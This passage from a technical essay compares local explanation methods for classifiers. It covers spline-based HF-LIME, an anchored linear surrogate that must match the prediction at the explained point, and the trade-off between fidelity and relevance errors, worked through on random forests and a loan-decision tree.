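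Users of HF-LIME may not benefit from all of this accuracy. To get one number per feature, the method aggregates the coefficients of all hinges that involve the feature. If this means adding them up, the result can be badly wrong. A straight line with slope b can be written as b · max(0, x − t) − b · max(0, t − x), and its two coefficients add up to zero. The feature would then appear to have no effect, even though the spline fits the line perfectly. Showing the user the curve would avoid this, though a curve for every feature takes longer to read than a list of weights. The study measured only error and had no human participants.

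### Forcing the surrogate to match the prediction

LIME's surrogate can disagree with the classifier at the explained point itself. In September 2026, Koriche and colleagues proposed linear explanations that can't. Their weights must satisfy

w · x = f(x)

with at most k non-zero weights, counting the intercept. They call this condition anchoring, but it has nothing to do with if-then anchors. Features are coded as −1 or +1, and samples become rarer as they differ from x on more features.

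They distinguish two errors. The fidelity error is the usual average squared difference between surrogate and model, divided by 4. The relevance error looks only at inputs to which the explanation gives the same score as x, and measures how much the model's outputs there differ from f(x). For an approved applicant, it is the share of inputs with the same score that the model refuses. They prove that

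relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ · fidelity error

where a larger σ keeps the samples closer to x. For k = 5 and σ = 1 the factor is 4.8, so even a modest fidelity error leaves the relevance error poorly constrained.

Koriche and colleagues tested neural networks on 16 data sets, explaining 10 points from each. For the eight classification tasks, the explainers received only the network's label. With k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples, LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact anchored solution on six of the eight. On the Nomao data, for example, LIME's error was 0.190 and the anchored solution's was 0.224. Koriche and colleagues attribute LIME's advantage to the fact that it doesn't have to match the prediction at x. They report that their own explanations had lower relevance errors across different values of k, σ and the sample size.

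The relevance result depends mostly on which features an explanation includes. Unless some weights cancel exactly, an input gets the same score as x only if it agrees with x on every included feature. Changing the sizes of the weights then doesn't change the relevance error, so a low error doesn't show that the weights are in the right proportions.

These networks don't have a tree's axis-parallel regions, but the effect of anchoring on the loan tree is easy to calculate. With normal samples centred on the applicant and no limit on the number of features, anchoring changes only the intercept, because the weight formula already subtracts f(x) from every output. The surrogate's output at the applicant's position rises from 0.716 to the correct 0.9. Its mean squared error over the neighbourhood rises from 0.028 to 0.062, and R-squared falls from 0.54 to slightly below zero. An analyst who compared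 only R-squared would reject the anchored surrogate, although both surrogates give the applicant the same weights.

### Whether a line is the wrong shape

Many of these methods respond to the objection that a linear surrogate has the wrong form for a step function. The objection is right if the goal is to reproduce the classifier's outputs. On the random forests, replacing the line with a spline removed nearly half of the error. For a classifier with one large jump, a surrogate with a single split would do even better.

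The usual reply is that the line only needs to summarise the direction and size of each feature's effect, not match every output. The *s-LIME* results partly support this, since the line identified nearly all the features that the Diabetes tree used despite its poor fit. A better fit can also improve the weights only so far, because a surrogate that reproduced the tree perfectly would have a slope of zero at the explained point. The line has a useful slope because it averages over the jumps, as the gradient of a blurred classifier does.

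I find the reply convincing for a forest whose small steps mostly go in one direction, because the line gives roughly the right slope and the spline adds detail about where the effect levels off. The reply is much weaker for the loan tree, where the debt weight has the right sign but greatly understates the drop just past the border. The condition "debt at most 10" would have shown the applicant where that drop occurs. When a feature's effect changes direction within the neighbourhood, even the sign of its weight can be misleading, and a spline or a surrogate tree could show the reversal.

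The published tests don't show how often this happens in real forests. HF-LIME's scores cover the whole output, and the other three head-to-head comparisons scored no tree models. A more direct test would change one input feature at a time and check whether the line or the spline better predicts the direction and size of the change in the forest's output.
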